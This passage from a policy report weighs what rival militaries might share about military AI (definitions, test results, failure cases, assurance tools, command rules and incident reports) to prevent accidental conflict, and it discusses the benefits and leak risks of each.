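When Los Alamos tried to revive its work with China in 2004, Hecker and his colleagues listed the benefits and risks of each proposed subject, along with ways to reduce the risks. The table below takes a similar approach to military AI. It covers whether a description is enough to pass the knowledge on, which Ding considers, and what the rival could gain or exploit, which Bucknall and colleagues consider. Neither study assessed these items, so the entries are this report's own judgments.

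| Knowledge | Is a description enough? | Likely benefit | Likely leak | Suitable channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Yes | Each side understands the other's promises and explanations. | Almost nothing, beyond a hint of what a state plans to automate. | Track II talks, then publication |
| Testing process | For an outline, yes. Doing it well takes experience. | The rival can judge what a test figure is worth. | Little from an outline. Detailed methods improve the rival's weapons. | Publication of the outline; Track II talks on common standards |
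| Test results | Yes, if the conditions come with them | The rival can better judge whether someone ordered a shot. | The system's weak points and the limits of its performance. | Confidential talks between militaries, limited to peacetime encounters |
| Failure cases | Yes | The rival can recognise an accident and look for the same fault in its own systems. | A way to trigger the fault. | General types in Track II talks; specific cases between militaries, after a repair |
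| Assurance tools, such as simulators and monitors | For a simple lock, yes. Most others need engineers or shared software. | The rival's systems cause fewer accidents. | Better enemy weapons and, with shared software, a risk of tampering. | Open civilian research for general tools; none for tools built around a weapon |
| Command rules | Yes | The rival knows who can order or stop an attack. | Approval times and what a system does when it loses its link. | Advance notices and talks between officers, without exact times |
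| Incident reports | For a first warning, yes. A convincing explanation takes more. | The rival may delay retaliation. | What the owner can detect, and sometimes why the system failed. | A military hotline, with a standard form |

Definitions, outlines of testing and basic command rules are the easiest to justify sharing. They can prevent mistakes while adding very little to the rival's strength, so by the earlier break-even calculation they are worth sharing even when the risk of war is fairly high. The same applies to a first incident report if it leaves out the cause.

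It is harder to decide which test results to share. A navy could publish how often its boats fire without an order when they meet fishing vessels in daylight, but withhold how well they detect a warship that is trying to hide. Both figures might come from the same trials, but the firing rate matters most for avoiding an accidental war, while detection matters more for winning a war fought on purpose. Publishing the firing rate could still help an adversary, since a boat that rarely fires at fishing vessels may also be slow to fire at a warship disguised as one.

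A navy can share a failure case more safely once it has repaired the fault on all its boats. A rival can then no longer use the description against them, but can still check its own software for the same fault. However, a delayed report comes too late to explain a recent shot caused by the faulty software, and engineers who retrain a neural network cannot always be sure that they have removed the fault. If a rival has already seen the failure, waiting protects the navy less, and a prompt explanation may be worth the risk.

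Assurance tools are the hardest to decide on because sharing them could prevent the most accidents but also strengthen the rival most. A lock on the gun is a good candidate for sharing because describing it doesn't help a rival aim, while a simulator of realistic naval battles is a poor one. General methods, such as ways to estimate how far test results apply to new conditions, fall in between. Civilian researchers already publish many of these, so a navy may protect little by refusing to discuss them. Its own experience of which methods work on real boats is more valuable and should not be shared, at least with a rival it might soon fight.

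When information needs interpretation, the channel matters as much as the content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement of American-Chinese AI talks will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. A duty officer can receive a notice that a boat has fired by mistake, but if the notice includes a failure rate, someone on the receiving side also has to know which trials produced it and whether the software has changed since.
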